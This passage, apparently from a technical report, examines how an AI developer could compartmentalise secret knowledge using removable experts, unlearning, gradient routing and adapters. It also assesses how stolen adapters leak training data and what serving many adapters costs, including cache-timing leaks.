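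Seven datasets stood in for the private owners' data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. Deleting all seven experts would leave the public model, so its scores show what the owners could take away.

| Test | Public model alone | With all seven private experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
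| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 52.4 |

Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41%, but the gain calculated from the averages in the table is 24%, and from those in the smaller test it is 30%. Making experts removable also lowers performance. In the smaller test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computing, scored 51.5.

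Shi and colleagues also removed only the news expert. The score for writing news fell, and the other scores hardly changed. This shows that an organisation can withdraw one expert without breaking the rest. It is a weak test of whether secrets are gone, though, because the public model could already write news quite well. A test of memorised text is more relevant. Given the opening words of documents from the mathematics dataset, FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly. A public model that had never seen the dataset reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one natural continuation.

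The guarantee does not fully hold if Ai2 uses an optional last step to improve the router. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble the private ones, and Ai2 then tunes the whole router on those public documents. Because the private data influenced which documents were chosen, it still slightly affects the other experts' lists after the owner withdraws. Skipping the step lowers the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a small loss in exchange for exact removal.

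### Shared layers that also change

FlexOlmo's experts learn by predicting text. Commercial models then go through post-training, where they learn to follow instructions, use tools and improve through trial and feedback. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to train separate experts for these later stages in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), and found that freezing the shared layers no longer worked. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 after they unfroze the layers that read and write tokens. For reinforcement learning, they had to unfreeze all the shared layers.

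Each expert therefore ends up with its own version of the shared layers, and their system, BAR, averages the versions. If the company later deletes an expert, that expert's contribution to the average remains. Morrison and colleagues don't test removal, but a company that has kept every expert's own version can fix this with fairly little compute by averaging the remaining versions again and retraining the router, which needs only 5% of the instruction data. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) discusses the same choice for a similar system and recommends keeping the full average, which gives better predictions, unless an organisation needs perfect unlearning.

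For the invented company's reinforcement-learning compartment, an adapter trained only on documents about the methods can leave the base model frozen. If the company wants an expert trained through practice with the methods, it may have to change the shared layers, which would make deletion more complicated.

### Unlearning inside one model

If the knowledge is already in a model's shared weights, there is no separate part to delete. Full retraining would work but may cost as much as the original model. Approximate unlearning instead continues to train the model for a short time with two aims: to do badly on the material it should forget and to stay good at everything else. A simple version minimises

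L(retain) − λ L(forget)

where each L is the model's average prediction error on a set of texts and λ sets the balance between the two aims. Nothing in this formula requires the model to match one that never saw the material, which is what Bourtoule and colleagues' definition demands. A model can satisfy the formula by learning not to produce the answer while most of the knowledge stays in its weights.

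Evaluations suggest that this often happens. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a little further training on the forgotten material quickly restored it, and even training on unrelated, harmless text brought some of it back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found rapid recovery with several common methods. Its own method resisted recovery better, but not as well as full retraining. *BLADE* (2026) reports excellent forgetting scores for a new method, but also reports that the method performs worse when the model trains on the forgotten material again.

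*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested many unlearned versions of four models and found that further training tended to restore the most knowledge where the unlearning method had scored best beforehand. Two of these methods had reduced one model's accuracy on the forgotten subject almost to chance, and further training restored 27 and 28 percentage points.

Knowledge that seems forgotten can also reappear without further training. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) retested unlearned models on multiple-choice questions they appeared to have forgotten, with the options reordered. On one benchmark, the models answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for a model retrained without the material. The gap was much smaller on a second benchmark, where the figures were 9% and 7%.

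Someone who retrains a model on a secret document must already have the document, which makes the harshest of these tests less alarming for a company than it sounds. But an insider may have part of a compartment and use it to recover more. The results with harmless text also suggest that the company's own routine training could bring back something it thought it had removed. Approximate unlearning still makes casual disclosure less likely, but the company can't treat the model as if it had never learned the secret.

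### Steering knowledge into removable weights

A compromise is to train one model on everything but steer the sensitive knowledge into weights that the developer can later remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this approach. A gradient lists how a training example would adjust each weight, and the method controls which weights each example can adjust. In one test, it steered learning from 20 words related to virology into a small part of a model with 0.7 billion weights. After the researchers removed that part, the model's predictions of text on dangerous biology worsened much more than its predictions of ordinary educational text.

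Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version with Anthropic called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The developer reserves a few weights in each layer and sorts the training data into three groups:

- Text labelled as sensitive adjusts only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learns to work without them.
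- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for ordinary users and can keep a complete copy for trusted ones.

The main test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the sensitive subject and a model of 254 million weights. To measure how thoroughly SGTM had removed biology, Shilov and colleagues retrained the model on biology until it predicted the subject as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without any articles on biology or related sciences. A model treated with RMU, a well-known unlearning method, took only 50. SGTM needed about 5% more computing to reach the same quality on other subjects.

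The method also works well when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to adjust them more than the rest of the model. In a test with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens improved the remaining weights' Spanish only as much as about one million would have improved an ordinary model's. This would help a company whose research methods appear in thousands of unsorted emails and code comments.

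SGTM does not meet Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, even with perfect labels. The shared weights train on unlabelled text while the reserved weights are active, so they adjust to what the reserved weights have learned. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, since the models were tiny and the tests measured prediction error rather than answers to dangerous questions.

### Several removable modules

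SGTM removes one subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. They tested it with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

The results are given as compute ratios. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The ratio for a removed subject does not fall to zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any text. With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as training a separate model for each set of permissions, using a fifth of the training compute.

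LoRA adapters on a base model that had never seen the sensitive subjects did just as well. But when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with LoRA, because the unlabelled sensitive text had gone into LoRA's base model. GRAM's modules also worked together without loss, whereas LoRA adapters generally got worse when more than one was active.

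GRAM is designed to remove knowledge only approximately. In this test, each batch of sensitive text had a 50% chance of adjusting the shared weights as well as its module. This helps the model learn the subject but leaves some of that knowledge in the shared weights after the module is deleted. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to five billion weights and do not know whether post-training would preserve the separation. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary, has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

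More recent work applies the idea to existing models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) steers unwanted behaviour into adapters on frozen models of up to 32 billion weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge out of a trained mixture-of-experts model and into new experts that a developer can remove. Removing those experts from a version of Qwen3.5 lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, while general-knowledge accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. If the removal holds up under further training, the method could help an AI developer whose best model has already learned the developer's research methods. Until someone shows that it does, a clean base model with separate adapters gives the stronger guarantee for material that the developer has labelled.

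### Copies that deletion does not reach

Deleting an adapter file removes one copy of what the adapter learned, and a company that has used it for a year will have other copies.

| Where the knowledge remains | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Backups and copies saved during training | Deleting each one, or destroying the key if they are encrypted |
| Merged adapters and adapters trained on several compartments | Rebuilding each one without the material |
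| Models distilled from the adapter | Deleting or retraining them |
| Past answers in logs, reports and code comments | Finding and deleting each one |
| People's memory | Nothing |

Saved training copies are easy to overlook when deleting a document because they exist to make deletion faster. SISA keeps one for every slice, and the document influences each copy made after it entered training. Jointly trained adapters add to the work, because the company has to retrain each one that includes the document's compartment.

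Distilled models are harder to trace. A company distils a model by training a smaller or faster one to imitate its answers. If the serving team distilled the pretraining engineer's assistant, the new model would learn parts of the data recipe without training on any document from that compartment. A search of its training data for the deleted document would find nothing. The company therefore needs to record which models and adapters supplied training data for others, starting before the first deletion request arrives.

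Labels on past answers would help the company find them, but it would miss any unlabelled copy in someone's notes. If a later base model was trained on old answers, deleting the adapter doesn't change that model. Employees will remember what they read, so the company has to rely on their nondisclosure agreements. An agent usually keeps nothing between sessions except the notes its software saves, which the company can delete if it knows where they are.

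## What an adapter reveals if it is stolen or tested

A company cannot delete a stolen copy of an adapter, so it needs to know how easily someone could steal one and what the thief would learn. Critics point out that an adapter puts a compartment's secrets in one small file. Supporters reply that the thief gets only that compartment, whereas someone who steals a credential-gated model gets everything it has learned and can probably train it to stop refusing.

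### File sizes and limits on outgoing data

Suppose the invented company's base model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, for a total of 140 gigabytes. An adapter with 1% as many weights takes up 1.4 gigabytes, and adapters for all four compartments take up 5.6 gigabytes.

Some developers limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold their models. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits. They help because a large model is much bigger than ordinary traffic. Suppose a developer's model gives a million answers a day at about two kilobytes each, or two gigabytes in total, and the developer sets the limit at four gigabytes a day to allow for busy days. A thief who uses all the spare capacity would need 70 days to get the base model out, but only about 17 hours for an adapter. Security staff have a good chance of noticing a ten-week transfer but could easily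 miss one that takes less than a day.

The limits therefore give adapters little protection, and the documents even less. Ten thousand documents of a thousand words each come to about 60 megabytes, so an adapter trained on them is more than 20 times as large. Any company with trade secrets already has to protect files that are too small for such limits to help. The adapter adds a second copy of the secrets, on machines that answer queries and are usually easier to reach than an archive.

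| Design | What a thief could copy from the serving machines | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One credential-gated model | All four compartments | 140 GB |
| One full model per compartment | One compartment per model | 140 GB each |
| One adapter per compartment | One compartment per file | 1.4 GB each |
| Retrieval | The documents themselves | About 60 MB per compartment |

The supporters' reply holds only if a thief who reaches one adapter cannot reach the others. A server that answers all six holders needs all four adapter files, and an intruder with administrator rights on it could copy them in under three days at the rate above. To limit the loss to one compartment, the company has to put the adapters on different servers or encrypt each with its own key. Even then, a stolen Union adapter trained on two compartments would expose both.

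### Whether the thief needs the base model

An adapter needs a base model to work. In h = Wx + BAx, the adapter file supplies A and B, but W belongs to the base model, and the input x at each layer depends on the base model's earlier layers. *LoRA-Leak* assumes that an attacker also has the base model, because people who publish adapters usually name the model they built on and anyone can download it.

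It is safe to assume that the thief has the base model if the company built its adapters on an open one. If the company used an unreleased model of its own, the thief also has to steal that model's 140 gigabytes, so the limits on outgoing data indirectly protect the adapters. This is a reason to prefer a private base model, as long as the company kept all four compartments out of that model's training data.

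The protection can also expire. A thief can keep an adapter for years and use it if someone else steals the base model or the company releases that model to the public. Before any such release, the company should check which adapters it ever trained on the model, including deleted ones.

### Membership tests on an adapter

*LoRA-Leak* measures how much someone with both files can learn about the training data. Its researchers trained adapters for three open models on 8,000 to 10,000 items from each of three collections: news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions. They then tried to distinguish 512 items in the training data from 512 similar items outside it.

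After three passes over the data, the best tests on Llama-2 reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. Comparing the adapted model with the base model helped in all three cases, and it helped most on the medical questions, raising the best AUC from 0.689 to 0.775. After ten passes, the AUC came close to 1.0. The researchers consider three passes more realistic, because further training makes a model worse at predicting new text. But users of a compartment's adapter want it to remember particular documents, which is why Fleshman and Van Durme trained for ten passes. The AUC near 1.0 is therefore probably the better guide for such adapters.

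The thief must supply a text to test, which limits what a membership test can reveal. A competitor could check whether a leaked memo is genuine, or which published papers the company put in its architecture compartment. The same scores might also help the competitor guess a missing fact. It could write the sentence "Computer code makes up N% of the pretraining data" with every number from 0 to 100, and see which version the adapter makes much more likely than the base model does. This would take only 101 short queries, though none of these papers tests the attack on a company's secrets.

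An attacker does not always have to steal the file. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that vLLM, a common program for serving models, can return the probability of each token in a prompt, and the paper's test needs nothing else from the model. Commercial services such as OpenAI's generally withhold these probabilities, according to *LoRA-Leak*. The company should also withhold them from everyone except its auditors, who need them to check that the adapters are separate.

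### PubMedQA from the thief's side

Jayaraman and colleagues' best membership test on PubMedQA reached an AUC of 1.00. It found 98% of the active cluster's articles and misidentified 1% of the others, which they counted as good separation. A thief could use the same test to work out what a compartment contains. Suppose the ten clusters are equal in size and the thief has all 200,000 articles but doesn't know which 20,000 belong to the stolen adapter. The test would correctly pick out 19,600 of them and wrongly add 1,800 others, so about 92% of the list would be right. The list would be much less accurate if few of the thief's articles had been in the training data. If only 100 in a million had been, the test would find 98 of them among roughly 10,000 false matches.

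The 1.00 probably overstates how well the adapter reveals whether an individual article was in its training data. The articles from outside the training data all came from other clusters, which covered different subjects. An adapter trained on articles about heart disease may also improve predictions for heart disease articles it wasn't trained on. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that many apparent successes against large pretrained models came from this kind of difference between the training texts and the texts they were compared with. A cleaner test would compare the training articles with other articles from the same cluster.

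Jayaraman and colleagues do report how much worse each model predicted unseen items than training items, as a difference in average loss. Converted to perplexity, their figures for Llama-3.1-8B show how many times higher perplexity was on the unseen items:

| Dataset | Separate adapters | One adapter for all compartments | Full fine-tuning on all compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 3.2 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
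| GPQA | 2.8 | 2.9 | 12.3 |
| SimpleQA | 4.4 | 2.6 | 18.4 |
| RCV1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 58.6 |
| PubMedQA | 1.4 | 1.1 | 34.1 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the model treats training items like any others. On PubMedQA the separate adapters had a ratio of 1.4, so they memorized their own articles to some extent, and subject matter alone does not explain the AUC.

Splitting the data limits a thief to one compartment but probably makes that compartment easier to read, a drawback that supporters of adapters rarely mention. On four of the five datasets in the table, the separate adapters had a clearly higher ratio than one adapter trained on everything. Each separate adapter has as many weights as the shared one but far fewer items to learn, so it can fit each item more closely. Full fine-tuning had by far the highest ratios, although part of the increase comes from worse predictions on new text. A full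 copy of the model for each compartment is harder to smuggle out than an adapter, but it may reveal more.

### Exact recall and the size of the training set

A membership test can only confirm that a text the thief already has was used in training. Recall is more dangerous because the thief can get the secret by asking a question. On SimpleQA, the separate Mistral adapters of Jayaraman and colleagues gave the exact answer to 60% of the questions used in training but only 3% of new ones, so nearly all of their success came from memory. The Llama results were similar. Compared with the separate adapters, full fine-tuning of Mistral on all the compartments raised exact recall from 60% to 91% on SimpleQA and from 38% to 92% on the Reuters news.

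A rate of 60% is poor for an engineer who needs the right setting for an expensive training run, but much more useful to a competitor, who would have paid for a list of promising methods even if four in ten were wrong. The competitor can test the most valuable ones. The thief has to guess what to ask, and the adapters may do worse on questions worded differently from those in training, but anyone who works in the field would know to ask about data proportions and learning rates.

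An adapter's weights can also reveal how much data it was trained on. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, showed this with adapters for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images:

1. They trained adapters on collections of known sizes.
2. For each layer, they split the product BA into independent directions and recorded the strength of each.
3. Given an unknown adapter, they found the known adapter with the most similar strengths, separately for each layer.
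4. Each layer voted for the size of its match, and the size with the most votes won.

The method works because an adapter overfits sooner when it is trained on a small collection, so its weights change more. For collections of one to six images, the method found the exact number 69% of the time, with an average error of 0.36 images. In a test that included larger collections, with five possible sizes from 1 to 1,000 images, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

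It is unclear how well this attack would work on a compartment of documents. Salama and colleagues tested only image models, with standard training settings and a short list of possible dataset sizes. A thief who didn't know the company's settings might mistake longer training for a smaller collection. The thief would also need the base model to train adapters for comparison. Even if the attack works on text, the number of documents about failed designs is a minor secret for an AI developer. Document counts could matter more to an intelligence agency that wants to hide how closely it watches a particular country.

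### Differentially private fine-tuning

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical defence against membership tests. At each step of training, the software limits how far any one item can change the weights and then adds random noise. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item and any set of outcomes O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

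Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one document can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from δ. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak, although known attacks may still fail.

*LoRA-Leak* tried private fine-tuning on Llama-2. The perplexity increases in the table are calculated from its reported losses on new text.

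| Training data | Best AUC, ordinary training | Best AUC, ε = 10 | Perplexity increase, ε = 10 | Perplexity increase, ε = 0.1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.77 | 0.54 | 13% | 139% | 31 times as long |
| Conversations | 0.72 | 0.53 | 4% | 24% | 7 times as long |
| Medical questions | 0.78 | 0.53 | 15% | 69% | 11 times as long |

The tests did little better than guessing even at ε = 10, but *LoRA-Leak* calls the method impractical because it lowers quality and lengthens training. An AI developer could easily run 31 times the computation for one small adapter, so the loss of quality matters more here than the training time.

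A bigger problem for compartments is that the guarantee makes the adapter behave almost as if any one document had been missing from its training data. If the learning-rate schedule appears in only one memo, a strong guarantee hides it from the pretraining engineer as well as the thief. If the schedule appears in a hundred memos, the adapter may learn it, but the guarantee for all hundred has an ε a hundred times larger and protects very little. Private fine-tuning makes more sense for an adapter that should learn general judgement from thousands of training runs without remembering the details of any one run.

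*LoRA-Leak* also found two less demanding defences. One is dropout, which switches off a random part of the adapter at each training step. At a rate of 95%, it lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 with little effect on predictions of new text. The other is to leave out of the adapter two kinds of matrix that seem to hold much of what it memorises. This lowered the best AUCs to between 0.62 and 0.65 but somewhat reduced quality on the medical questions. Neither defence guarantees protection. The paper measures usefulness by predictions of new text, so its results don't show whether cleared users would still get the facts they need.

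### Encrypted adapters and protected hardware

The company can encrypt each adapter with its own key and let a server fetch the key only when a cleared user needs that adapter. This adds very little overhead and makes a stolen disk or backup useless. Encryption does not stop an intruder on the running server, because ordinary software has to decrypt the weights in memory before it can use them.

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, propose a way to split the weights so that the stored files are useless on their own. They designed it for phones, whose owners can inspect everything in ordinary memory:

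1. The developer finds the strongest few directions of each base matrix W, usually four, and calls them L. The phone stores only W − L, which no longer works as a model.
2. The developer adds the missing part to the adapter, giving BA + L.
3. It splits this sum into directions again. The strongest become a key that stays in protected hardware, and the rest become the adapter file.
4. It scrambles the file's two matrices in a way that leaves their product unchanged, so that the file looks like an ordinary adapter.

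An authorised phone adds the three parts together and gets W + BA, which is exactly the original adapted model. Most of the tests used Stable Diffusion. On a phone, the extra work increased the running time of part of the model by 0.22%. Without the key, the model produced meaningless images. In a smaller test with Llama 3, removing L raised the base model's perplexity by almost 8,800.

The protection against retraining is weaker. On a measure of how well pictures match their descriptions, the intact image model scored 0.267 and the locked one 0.118. An attacker who retrained the locked model on 100,000 images raised its score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Ahn and colleagues claim practical resistance to such attacks, not the mathematical security of ordinary encryption. They also assume that nobody can get the key out of the hardware.

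*LoREnc* also looks like a poor fit for a company that builds on an open base model. The strongest directions of a base matrix are normally much stronger than anything in an adapter, so the key would consist mostly of L, and the adapter file would keep most of BA. A thief could download the original W and add the file to that instead of to the damaged base. This follows from the algebra, but Ahn and colleagues do not demonstrate it, since their main tests combine the locked adapter with the damaged base model. If it is right, the method protects a secret base model much better than it protects a compartment.

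Confidential computing protects the adapter while it runs. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that even the server's administrator cannot read it. The processor also sends the key service a signed statement of which software is running, and the service releases the adapter's key only to software that the company has approved. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* uses such hardware to run one owner's adapter. This suits the invented company because some of the people it wants to keep out run its servers. But those engineers also write the serving software, and one of them could add a line that saves the decrypted adapter to a file. The company would need someone else to review each new version before the key service accepts it.

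## What it costs to serve many adapters or many models

Putting several compartments on one server is cheaper than giving each its own server. *ServerlessLoRA* (2025) observes that models adapted from the same base share 99% of their weights. A company that runs a full copy for each compartment therefore pays mostly to store and run duplicate weights.

### One base model and many adapters

When a graphics processor (GPU) generates one answer at a time, it must read all the model's weights from memory for every token, but it does little arithmetic with each weight. Servers therefore process requests in batches, so that one reading of the weights serves many users. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, found that a step took 11 milliseconds for a single short request and 13 for a batch of 32. With longer texts, the time only doubled, from 17 milliseconds for one request to 34 for the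 batch.

Normally, all the requests in a batch must use the same model. LoRA relaxes this rule because it keeps the base weights W separate from the adapter. If request i uses the adapter for compartment c, a layer computes

hᵢ = Wxᵢ + B_c A_c xᵢ

The server computes Wxᵢ for the whole batch at once, then adds the small product for each request's adapter. At rank 16, the small product for a 4096 by 4096 matrix takes 0.8% as many multiplications as Wxᵢ.

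Punica, a system by Chen and colleagues, uses GPU code that computes the small matrix products for many adapters at once. They tested it with 1,000 requests that each used a different adapter. On one GPU, a Llama-2 model with seven billion weights generated about 1,044 tokens per second, and it was about as fast when all the requests used the same adapter. They report 12 times the throughput of existing systems, which could batch only requests for the same adapter, while adding about 2 milliseconds of delay per token. This comparison is out of date because vLLM, one of those systems, has since adopted Punica's method.

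*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) served far more adapters. It stores them in the server's main memory and copies one to the GPU only when a request in the current batch needs it. The table shows how many requests per second one 80 GB GPU handled when running a Llama model with seven billion weights and adapters of rank 8.

| Adapters | One shared base model | A full copy for each adapter |
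|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory |

Going from five adapters to 2,000 reduced throughput by only 5%. Adapters that have to remember documents may need a higher rank, but even with a mixture of ranks up to 64, throughput fell by about 10%. These figures assume one adapter per request. If a user with two clearances needs both adapters run separately, the server does twice the work.

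### When the adapters no longer fit

A server also keeps a key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for each token of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. On a busy server, this cache takes up most of the GPU memory that the base model leaves free, and the adapters have to share the rest. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), waiting in a queue is the main reason requests miss their target time for the first token. A request can skip the queue only if its adapter is already in GPU memory or can be loaded immediately into a free slot.

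*CLIMB* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that delays can rise suddenly once there are more adapters in use than slots, because the server has to keep fetching adapters and each fetch also holds up other users' requests. In a test designed to cause this problem, the slowest 1% of priority requests waited at least 38.7 seconds for their first token. CLIMB keeps requests in an outside queue until there is room for their adapters, lets priority requests go first, and gives the other adapters turns. This cut the wait from 38.7 seconds to 13.1 while the server still handled 10.66 requests per second. Priority requests spent only about 0.13 seconds inside the engine, so nearly all the remaining delay came from the queue.

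This doesn't contradict Sheng and colleagues' results. The table above gives average throughput, which can be high even when a few users wait a very long time. Their test requests were also short, at no more than 512 tokens each, so they needed little KV cache.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from FlexOlmo's) measured delays under more varied demand in *ELORA*, a paper for the HPCA 2026 computer-architecture conference. They tested vLLM with 50 adapters on a Llama-2 model of 34 billion weights. The average wait for the first token was 1.4 seconds for chatbots, 2.5 for translation and 2.3 for personal agents, with a peak of nearly 9 seconds in the translation test.

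The cause was vLLM's fixed division of memory, which reserved 20% of the available space for adapters and 80% for KV caches. For part of the translation test, the KV caches ran out of space while about 40% of the adapters' space was empty. Later, the number of adapters in demand rose from 29 to 48, and the adapters ran out of space instead. On average, 42% of the cached conversation data was useless because its adapter was no longer in GPU memory.

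ELORA puts adapters and conversations in one pool and never keeps a conversation on the GPU without its adapter. Compared with vLLM, it reduced the average wait for the first token by 45.7% and handled 78.9% more requests before the average wait exceeded half a second.

### Memory and idle hardware

The invented AI developer's base model takes up 140 GB and each of its adapters 1.4 GB. Four full copies need 560 GB, whereas one base model with four adapters needs 145.6 GB. Suppose the company has eight GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total:

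| Design | Weights | Left for conversations and other working data |
|---|---|---|
| Four full copies, two GPUs each | 560 GB | 80 GB, in four separate parts of 20 GB |
| One base model with four adapters | 145.6 GB | 494.4 GB, shared by everyone |

The shared design has about six times as much room for conversations. Six full copies, one for each holder's set of clearances, would need 840 GB and would not fit.

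Four adapters may be enough to cause the delays that CLIMB describes, depending on the server. On a server with two of these GPUs, the base model leaves 20 GB of memory free. If the software reserves 20% of that for adapters, only two of the four fit at once. With all eight GPUs, the same setting leaves room for 71.

Full copies also leave hardware idle. Suppose the people and agents cleared for the data recipe ask its model 200 questions a day, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The recipe's two GPUs work for an hour and 40 minutes a day and are idle the other 93% of the time. No other compartment may use them, even if it has a long queue. On shared hardware, Punica's scheduler sends each new request to the busiest GPU that still has room, so the other GPUs empty and the company can use them for other work.

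The saving from sharing shrinks as demand grows. Suppose the company runs 30,000 research agents at once, and each agent's conversation takes up 1 GB. If the agents share eight-GPU servers that each hold all four adapters, they need 61 servers. If each compartment has its own servers instead, and 15,000 agents work on inference code, 9,000 on reinforcement learning, 5,900 on the architecture and 100 on the data recipe, the four groups need 30, 18, 12 and 1 servers, also 61 in total. Most of the waste is in the smallest compartment, which uses a fifth of the free memory on its server. Each compartment would also need its own spare capacity for busy periods.

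Idle hardware is therefore a strong argument against isolating many small compartments, but a weak one against isolating a few large ones. It also counts against isolating material such as the record of failed designs, which seems best suited to isolation but has few users. Two mostly idle GPUs are a small expense for an AI developer and may be worth it for one very valuable secret, but twenty such compartments would be harder to justify.

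### Leaks through shared caches

The saving comes from running different compartments on the same chips and caches, which physical separation forbids. Operators who share them also lose the simpler approval that supporters claim for isolated models.

Part of the risk comes from timing. After answering a question, a server usually keeps the KV cache for a while so that it can skip reprocessing the opening of a later prompt that starts the same way. Addagada (*Governing the KV Cache*, 2026) measured the effect on a seven-billion-parameter model with a 2,119-token opening. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process the opening and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was cached. If users share the cache, one user can learn from these delays whether another has recently sent a particular text. Addagada cites three research groups that used this to recover other users'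 prompts, with success rates of up to 100% in some settings.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the leak was stronger for long prompts and large models, and almost disappeared on heavily loaded servers, where queueing hid the timing difference. A small, quiet internal service with a large model is therefore more exposed than a busy public one.

Separate adapters prevent some of this leakage. Shi and colleagues explain that an adapter changes the contents of the KV cache, so each adapter needs its own cache. A prompt that the server processed with the data recipe's adapter can't speed up one that uses the inference-code adapter. But if the head of research pastes part of the recipe into a question for the inference-code adapter, the code-repair agent, which uses the same adapter, could tell from the time its own requests take whether it has guessed the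 beginning of the head's prompt. Retrieval is more exposed, because everyone uses the same model and the secret passages are in the prompts.

The company can stop users from sharing caches, but this makes the service slower. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that defences of this kind increased the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. On smaller models, the wait grew several-fold as the load rose.

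CacheSolidarity and Mirage try to avoid this overhead by acting only on suspicious behaviour. CacheSolidarity stops sharing a text once several users have reused it in a suspicious way. This allowed up to 70% more cache reuse than separating all users, and up to 30% lower delay, but it protected only about 96% of the test prompts. Mirage keeps using the cache but delays answers to users who seem to be probing it, so they can't tell whether a text was cached. It doesn't claim to hide what the first few probes reveal. Neither meets the absolute standard that Jayaraman and colleagues set for access control.

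A company that already labels its prompts could do better by choosing a secret value, called a salt, according to each prompt's label. vLLM can mix this salt into the index it uses to find cached text, so that a prompt matches only text with the same salt. The head's question would carry the labels for both the recipe and the inference code, so it would never match a prompt from the code-repair agent. Two engineers who ask about the same inference code could still share a cache.

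Standard instructions that open every prompt contain no secrets, so the company could leave them unsalted. Addagada estimates that this keeps about 93% of the benefit of sharing for a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, but calculated the figure from the measured delays rather than testing it. vLLM's current setting applies the salt to the whole prompt.

Some information would still leak through delays. If the code-repair agent waits because the server has moved its adapter out of GPU memory, the agent can infer that other compartments are busy. This hardly matters to an AI developer, but an intelligence agency might not want one team to know when another is active.

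Efficient serving can also put secret knowledge on more machines. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system that moves adapters between servers as demand changes and puts popular ones on several servers at once. Local disks were too slow, so the adapters stay in memory. This design conflicts with the advice to keep each adapter on its own server, and with keeping it encrypted until a cleared user needs it. Protected hardware might help, but *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* does not measure how much it would slow such a service and leaves that to future work.

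### Sharing less than a whole server

A company could share the base model but run each adapter on a separate machine, as *Symbiosis* (2025) describes. Each compartment's machine holds its adapter and KV cache. For each layer, it sends the input x to a central service, receives Wx, and adds BAx. The company stores the 140 GB base model once, and the adapter file never leaves the compartment.

The central service still receives the numbers that pass through each layer, and *Symbiosis* shows that whoever runs the service could work out the adapter's effect from them. To prevent this, the compartment's machine adds random noise n to the input x. Because the layer is linear, the machine can subtract Wn from W(x + n) and get Wx exactly. But it must first get Wn by sending n to the same service, whose operator might recognise the noise later. *Symbiosis* suggests changing the noise regularly or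 alternating between several values. This makes the adapter harder to recover, but it protects the adapter less than keeping the whole computation inside the compartment.

Compression creates a less obvious security problem. *Compress then Serve* represents thousands of adapters with one shared set of matrices, called a basis, plus a small matrix for each adapter. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) warns that deriving such a basis directly from private adapters may raise concerns about data isolation, and that adding or removing a user requires recomputing it. With a shared basis, the data recipe would influence weights that the code-repair agent's requests use, so the system would no longer have noninterference. Deleting the recipe's own matrix would not remove its influence from the basis. An organisation with four or even forty compartments has little reason to accept this just to save memory.

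### Staff

Before releasing each adapter or model, staff also have to test whether it answers accurately and follows the company's safety rules. Afterwards they have to monitor its use and fix faults. Adapters need these tests as much as full copies do, because each one changes how the model behaves.

Adapters also need an audit that isolated models can largely do without. Jayaraman and colleagues' index compares every pair of compartments, so four compartments require six comparisons and twenty require 190. Software can do most of this work, but someone with the right clearances has to investigate any failure.

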